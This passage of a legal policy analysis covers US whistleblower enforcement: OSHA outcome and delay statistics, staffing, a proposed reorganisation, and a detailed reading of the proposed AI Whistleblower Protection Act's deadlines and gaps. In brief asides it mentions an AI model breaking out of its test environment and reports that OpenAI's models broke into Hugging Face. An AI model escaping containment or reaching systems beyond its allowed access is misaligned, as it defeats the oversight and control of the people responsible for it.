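Jacobs and Freeman have the better reading of the text, though Straub is right about its consequences. Congress could have written a clearer rule, as it did in the trucking law, which expressly lets the Secretary enforce preliminary orders in court. Under SOX, a worker with a preliminary order may have to choose between keeping an order that the employer ignores and giving it up for a trial. An employer that refuses to comply takes a financial risk, because back pay keeps growing and the employer will owe it if it loses.

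### How complaints end at OSHA

Few complainants obtain a reinstatement order. The law requires OSHA to publish the outcomes of its investigations, and the table shows the totals for fiscal years 2018 to 2023 (October 2017 to September 2023).

| Outcome at OSHA | SOX | Railroad law | Trucking law | AMLA | All laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding for the worker | 9 (1%) | 20 (2%) | 27 (1%) | 0 | 203 (1%) |
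| Settled | 156 (19%) | 168 (13%) | 436 (22%) | 3 | 4,570 (24%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58%) | 895 (68%) | 1,226 (63%) | 11 | 10,808 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 83 (10%) | 113 (9%) | 201 (10%) | 7 | 3,097 (16%) |
| Kicked out to court | 89 (11%) | 122 (9%) | 56 (3%) | 0 | 325 (2%) |
| Total | 803 | 1,318 | 1,946 | 21 | 19,003 |

SOX and railroad complainants account for about two-thirds of kick-outs. AMLA's 21 cases are too few to support any conclusion about how often its complainants win or leave for federal court. The data also contain at least one apparent mistake, a 2021 kick-out under the pipeline safety law, which has no kick-out provision.

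These figures cover only OSHA's part of the process, so they understate how many workers go to court. A case still counts as dismissed if the worker objects to the dismissal and later moves the case to court from the ALJ or ARB stage. Gulden and Burch went to court after a merit finding, so their suit would not appear as a kick-out either. Their order came in the first week of fiscal 2023, a year in which OSHA recorded two SOX merit findings. The figures also omit the results of later hearings, the value of each settlement, and complaints that OSHA closed without opening a case. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and docketed (opened for investigation) 3,352.

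A merit rate of 1% means that workers should not count on OSHA to order reinstatement, but it does not mean that the other 99% of complaints were unfounded. Employers have good reason to settle cases they expect to lose, and some workers with strong claims go to court before OSHA rules. OSHA may also dismiss a complaint because the worker filed late or the law did not cover the job. The rate does not measure the quality of OSHA's investigations either, since careful screening and superficial work could both produce many dismissals. Distinguishing between them would require data on how often ALJs and juries later disagree with OSHA.

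More recent results for each law are hard to find. In May 2026, the newest year on OSHA's data page was fiscal 2023. Budget documents give totals for 2025 but do not list SOX or AMLA cases separately or give their outcomes.

### How long cases take

The Labor Department's budget requests for fiscal 2027 contain the latest figures on delay. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* covers investigations, and the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification Departmental Management* covers the ALJs and the ARB.

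| Stage | Time limit in the law | Fiscal 2025 figure | What it measures | Target or projection for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | 60 days | 151 days | Average age of open investigations | 185 days |
| ALJ | No fixed number of days | 14 months | Open cases set against the number decided in a year | 22 months |
| ARB | 120 days after the hearing concludes | 8.8 months | Average processing time | 12 months or less |

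OSHA's average of 151 days covers open cases under all 25 laws and counts only the time they have already waited, so a typical investigation may well last longer. The average open case is two and a half times as old as the 60-day target allows and only a month short of the 180 days after which SOX and AMLA complainants can move to federal court. The average has fallen from 187 days in 2024, and special teams cut the backlog of the oldest cases by 24% in 2025. But OSHA's goals for the average age of open cases are modest, at 260 days for 2026 and 185 for 2027, both longer than the 180-day wait.

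The ALJ figure is a rough estimate of the wait, based on the backlog rather than on how long finished cases took. At the end of fiscal 2025, the judges had 725 open cases in the category that includes whistleblower complaints, and they had decided 631 during the year. At that pace, they would need about 14 months to decide the open cases. They expect to decide only 500 cases and receive 600 new ones in each of the next two years. Whistleblowers also compete for the judges' time with injured civilian contractors from overseas military sites, who filed fewer than 1,000 cases in 2016 and almost 8,800 in 2025.

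The ARB is faster, but it received 94 appeals in 2025 and closed 73, so its backlog is growing too. The three figures add up to about 28 months, more than twice the longest kick-out waiting period, though the sum is only a rough indication because the figures measure different things.

### Staffing

OSHA's whistleblower program had the equivalent of 145 full-time employees in 2023, 130 in 2024 and 114 in 2025, according to the five-year history in OSHA's budget request. New cases rose from 3,243 in 2023 to 3,352 in 2025, which would mean an increase from about 22 to 29 per employee. However, another table in the same request gives the actual number of employees for 2025 as 141. If that is correct, the workload per employee barely changed in 2025, and most of the fall in staffing came in 2026, for which both tables give 114.

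Conn Maciel Carey uses the lower number and reports that investigators' caseloads are still increasing, based on its dealings with them. OSHA plans to complete 2,574 cases in fiscal 2026, about a fifth fewer than the 3,245 it completed in 2025. Unless new cases fall as well, the improvement in waiting times may not last.

### The proposed Office of Civil Rights

The same budget request would split the program from fiscal 2027, leaving OSHA with only Section 11(c) cases and 76 employees. Complaints under the other 24 laws, including SOX and AMLA, would go to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, along with 38 employees. The new office would have a total of 110 employees and a budget of $35.4 million. It would also handle discrimination complaints from the department's own staff and check how federal contractors treat veterans and disabled people.

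The administration argues that the other laws have slowed OSHA down and weakened its work on safety complaints. The Department of Labor also expects that a separate office could hire and train specialists more easily, particularly for the complex financial laws.

Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, called the plan "boxology" in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026). He said OSHA needed money to clear its backlog and predicted that cases sent to a smaller office would "rot". Hema Steele, a lawyer at Conn Maciel Carey, worried that complaints involving both Section 11(c) and another law could expose an employer to two overlapping investigations.

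The numbers only partly support Miller. A third of the staff would move with roughly 30% of the complaints, which looks proportionate. But the department says these cases may take longer because each law has its own requirements. It also plans to cross-train employees across the new office's programs, which fits poorly with the promise of specialists. Investigating a bank's money-laundering controls requires different knowledge from checking a contractor's hiring of veterans.

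The move would not change a complainant's deadlines, remedies or right to go to court, because those come from the statutes. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the Secretary can reassign the investigations without new legislation. The budget for the new office is more doubtful, since Congress sets it. In April 2026, Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, promised to throw the president's budget "in the trash". The plan also depends on closing the office that oversees federal contractors, which Congress had funded for 2026 even though the administration had tried to defund it.

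## From 2021 to 2026: the anti-money-laundering model and the AI bill

The AI bill's enforcement clause closely follows the Anti-Money Laundering Act (AMLA), which Congress passed in January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization act. The bill sends whistleblower complaints to the Secretary of Labor and does not name OSHA, so whichever office investigates them would have more work.

### Whom and what the AI bill protects

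The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer is anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for their work, so the bill applies to a hospital that uses diagnostic AI as well as to the company that built it. It protects reports of:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI;
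- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill protects a worker who turns out to be wrong, as long as the worker's belief was reasonable. Workers can report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. The bill does not protect reports to journalists.

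The clause on dangers matters most for AI companies, because a danger can be serious without anyone breaking a law. For example, an engineer might find that a model can break out of its test environment, and her managers might continue the tests anyway. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) traces the bill partly to a 2024 open letter in which AI company employees wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

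Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a worker would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. This somewhat overstates the burden, since a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate should be enough. But the words could leave workers unprotected when they first report a danger. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger on the day she finds it, nobody has yet had a chance to respond. If the manager fires her the next day, the company could argue that she had not reported a failure to respond.

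### The two enforcement clauses compared

| Point | AMLA | AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Complaint to the Secretary of Labor | Same |
| Agency procedure and burdens of proof | AIR21's, with some exceptions | AIR21's, with some exceptions |
| Deadline for the complaint | 90 days, taken from AIR21 | None of its own |
| Kick-out | After 180 days without a final decision, unless the complainant's bad faith caused the delay | Same |
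| Jury in federal court | Either side can have one | Same |
| Back pay | Double, with interest | Same |
| Other relief | Reinstatement, compensatory damages, legal costs and any other appropriate remedy | Same |
| Waivers | Void, including arbitration agreements signed before the dispute | Void, including agreements to arbitrate or mediate before seeking relief |
| Reports made as part of the job | Expressly protected | No express provision |
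| Employers left out | Banks and credit unions already subject to certain other whistleblower laws | None |

The row on job duties could matter to people who test AI systems for dangers as their job. An employer might argue that a tester who files a critical report is doing the job rather than blowing the whistle. AMLA's text largely rules out that argument. The AI bill's wording is broad enough to cover such a report, but Congress could remove any doubt by copying AMLA's phrase.

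### What the AI bill takes from AIR21

The bill applies AIR21's "rules and procedures" to complaints, and the most important of these is the filing deadline. OSHA reads similar wording in AMLA as adopting AIR21's 90-day limit, so it would almost certainly read the AI bill the same way. Congress wrote a longer period into SOX and could do the same for AI workers.

AIR21 also lets the Secretary order a complainant to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees if the Secretary finds that the complaint was frivolous or brought in bad faith. The amount is too small to deter a well-paid engineer, but the finding could hurt her reputation.

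The AI bill would also carry over AIR21's unsolved problems. It has no clause that lets a court enforce a preliminary reinstatement order, so an AI company could refuse to comply, as Exxon did under SOX. Gitau and colleagues suggest allowing injunctions once there is reasonable cause to find retaliation. This would fix the problem if Congress clearly gave district courts the power to issue them. Employers could also challenge the department's hearings for lack of a jury, as BNSF successfully did in the Eighth Circuit.

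OSHA would probably write a procedural rule for the new law, but workers should not wait for it. OSHA issued its AMLA rule in January 2025, four years after the law passed, and had already closed AMLA cases by then.

### A dated example

Suppose the bill becomes law in its present form before the end of 2026. On February 2, 2027, an AI company dismisses an engineer who had warned her managers and a federal regulator about a dangerous model, and it tells her the same day. She files her complaint on April 1.

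| Date in 2027 | What happens | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | The company dismisses her, and the 90 days begin | File at once, by telephone if she likes |
| April 1 | She files on day 58, and the 180 days begin | Give OSHA her evidence and reply to the company's answer |
| May 3 | The 90 days end | Nothing further, since she has already filed |
| May 31 | OSHA's 60 days end | Object within 30 days of receiving any findings against her; otherwise wait |
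| September 28 | The 180 days end | Sue from the next day if there is no final decision, or stay with the department |

If OSHA has not finished by May 31, she cannot yet go to court, and OSHA faces no penalty. If it rejects her complaint that day and she receives the findings immediately, she has until June 30 to object. If she misses that date, the rejection becomes final and she also loses the option to move the case to federal court in September. If OSHA instead orders the company to reinstate her, she can return to work while the case continues, if the company obeys.

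On September 29 she can choose to stay with the department or move her case to federal court. If she stays, any preliminary reinstatement order remains in effect and she postpones the cost of a lawsuit. If she goes to court, she can have a jury, but a preliminary order would probably lapse, as it did for Gulden and Burch.

If she filed on May 4 instead of May 3, OSHA would dismiss the complaint as late unless she had grounds for an extension. A federal court would probably dismiss her suit too, since the right to move the case there depends on a proper complaint to the department. She would then lose the chance of getting the bill's remedies, including reinstatement and double back pay, however strong her evidence. She might still have a claim under state law, or under SOX if she had also reported fraud at a public company.

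Her deadline could also be earlier than she thinks. If the company told her on January 19 that her job would end on February 2, the 90 days would run out on April 19. Her complaint of April 1 would still be on time, but one filed on May 1 would be late.

### How long she has to sue

The bill has separate time limits for the court action. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the important facts. She may never sue more than ten years after the retaliation.

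Gitau and colleagues summarize the first two limits as "whichever is later". The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a limit of at least three years. A worker who relied on either description could think she had years to act, but she has only 90 days to make the complaint that any lawsuit depends on.

The bill's wording also points to a stricter rule. If a suit may not begin after six years or after three years from discovery, either limit is enough to bar it. The engineer knew about her dismissal at once, so on this reading she would normally have to sue by February 2, 2030. On the "whichever is later" reading, she would have until February 2, 2033.

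The ten-year cap supports the later date. Under the strict reading, no suit could begin after year six, so a ten-year cap would have no effect. Suppose that in February 2027 the company also secretly warned another employer against hiring the engineer, and she found out in 2035. Under the strict reading, her time to sue would have run out in 2033, before she knew about the warning. Under the other reading, she would have three years from finding out, but the cap would end that period early, in February 2037. She would still need to complain to the department first, presumably within 90 days of finding out.

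The False Claims Act, which concerns fraud against the government, combines the same three periods and adds the words "whichever occurs last". The AI bill and the Dodd-Frank Act's retaliation clause both omit those words and are otherwise very similar, so courts would probably look to decisions under Dodd-Frank. Congress most likely meant the later date, but it should add the missing words to the bill.

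Until it does, a careful complainant should treat three years as the limit. The department's targets and projections for 2027 add up to roughly 40 months across OSHA, the ALJs and the ARB. On the strict reading, someone who stays with the department for the whole process could lose her right to sue while still waiting for the ARB to decide.

### Progress in Congress up to December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, according to U.S. Senate records. Two other Republicans and three Democrats joined him as sponsors, and the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no action since then. Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. The House version, led by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, went to the Education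 and Workforce Committee. If the bills don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried to pass AI whistleblower protections faster by proposing amendment 6115 to the 2027 defense authorization bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those in the 2025 AI bill. This suggests that the amendment keeps the Labor Department complaint procedure and the right to move a case to federal court if the department hasn't decided it within 180 days. The paper also says the amendment extends coverage to contractors, but the AI bill already covers them.

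A defense bill is a sensible choice, since Congress passes one every year and AMLA became law as part of one. But the amendment is one of many. The *Congressional Record* for June 24 lists more than 200 amendments to the defense bill, and the Senate set this one aside for possible later consideration. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

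In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broader AI bill, the Great American AI Act. It has its own whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labor groups oppose the draft, so its whistleblower protections could fail because of disputes over other parts of the bill.

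Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was awaiting a committee vote in August. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes an effort to add rules on containing AI systems after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The act had not become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Trahan also joined Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Tom Kean Jr. in introducing the **FTC Whistleblower Act** on October 9, 2026. The bill would protect current and former employees who report consumer protection or antitrust violations to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Schakowsky's office. Unlike the AI bill, it would also create incentives to report. It could protect an engineer who reported that a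 chatbot company was deceiving parents about safety, but it would not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

The enforcement clause is important for workers comparing these bills because it sets out where to complain, how soon, and whether they can sue. A law can protect whistleblowers without a kick-out, the right to move a case to federal court. AIR21 is one example.

### The arguments over the AI bill

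The National Whistleblower Center argues that the kick-out protects workers from long delays at the department and from having a single judge decide their case. An article in the National Law Review argues that any AI whistleblower law must include a right to sue in federal court with a jury, and cites the Taxpayer First Act as a model. The kick-out limits how long the department can hold a case, but it does not guarantee a quick result. Murray's jury reached its verdict more than five years after he first complained.

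OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues for the AI bill over California's frontier AI law because the bill protects more people and more kinds of reports. Sayidali and colleagues note that the California law protects safety reports only when they concern catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They also support the AI bill but identify three gaps in it and the related proposals.

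The AI bill stops a company from using a non-disclosure agreement to take away a whistleblower's rights, but this helps only someone who has already spoken. An engineer who is still deciding whether to report may stay silent because she fears a lawsuit, even one she would win. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule addresses this by making it a violation to impose an agreement that stops people from reporting to the agency. In fiscal 2024, one case under the rule led to an $18 million penalty.

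Congress could copy the rule, but it would also need to choose an agency to enforce it. The AI bill relies on complaints from workers who have suffered retaliation, and a worker who signs an agreement and stays silent has no reason to file one.

Outside researchers often test AI models without being paid by the developer. The developer can cut off their access if it dislikes what they find, and the bill gives them no remedy. If they work for a testing organization, the bill forbids that organization to punish them for reporting another company's AI to a regulator. The bill does not stop the AI developer from retaliating, and it does not protect testers who report the problem only to the developer.

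Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone with access to an AI system under a written agreement, and letting them go straight to federal court where the Labor Department route does not suit them. Going straight to court makes sense for a tester who has lost access to a system rather than a job, since reinstatement and back pay would help them little.

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, which are hard to sell without the company's help, and can threaten to take those shares back. In 2024, an OpenAI researcher risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even double back pay might not make up for a loss of that size.

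The bill already forbids "post-employment" retaliation. A court might apply that ban to a company that takes back a former employee's shares, and might award the value of the shares as compensatory damages. Sayidali and colleagues propose one sentence that would expressly make taking back shares a form of retaliation. This would be an easy improvement, but courts would still have to value the shares, and they could disagree about what shares in a private company are worth.

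Gitau and colleagues also want companies that retaliate to be fined up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million for one violation. A fine that size would deter a large company more than owing one engineer back pay. But Congress should have the government seek the fines in court, because after *Jarkesy*, a large penalty imposed inside the Labor Department would invite a constitutional challenge.

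Employers worry about the bill's breadth. In *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warns of complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and "other subjective concerns". It also notes that the bill could cover every business that uses AI tools, and that companies may need to rewrite their non-disclosure agreements and keep more records of internal complaints.

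The criticism of the bill's breadth is fair, because a retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants could face a complaint under a law its sponsors designed mainly for AI companies. The worry about subjective concerns is weaker, because the worker's belief must be reasonable and the danger must be substantial and specific. The bill also limits the risk to trade secrets by protecting only reports made to the government or within the company. Employers would have more reason to resist the proposal by Gitau and colleagues, which would also protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.
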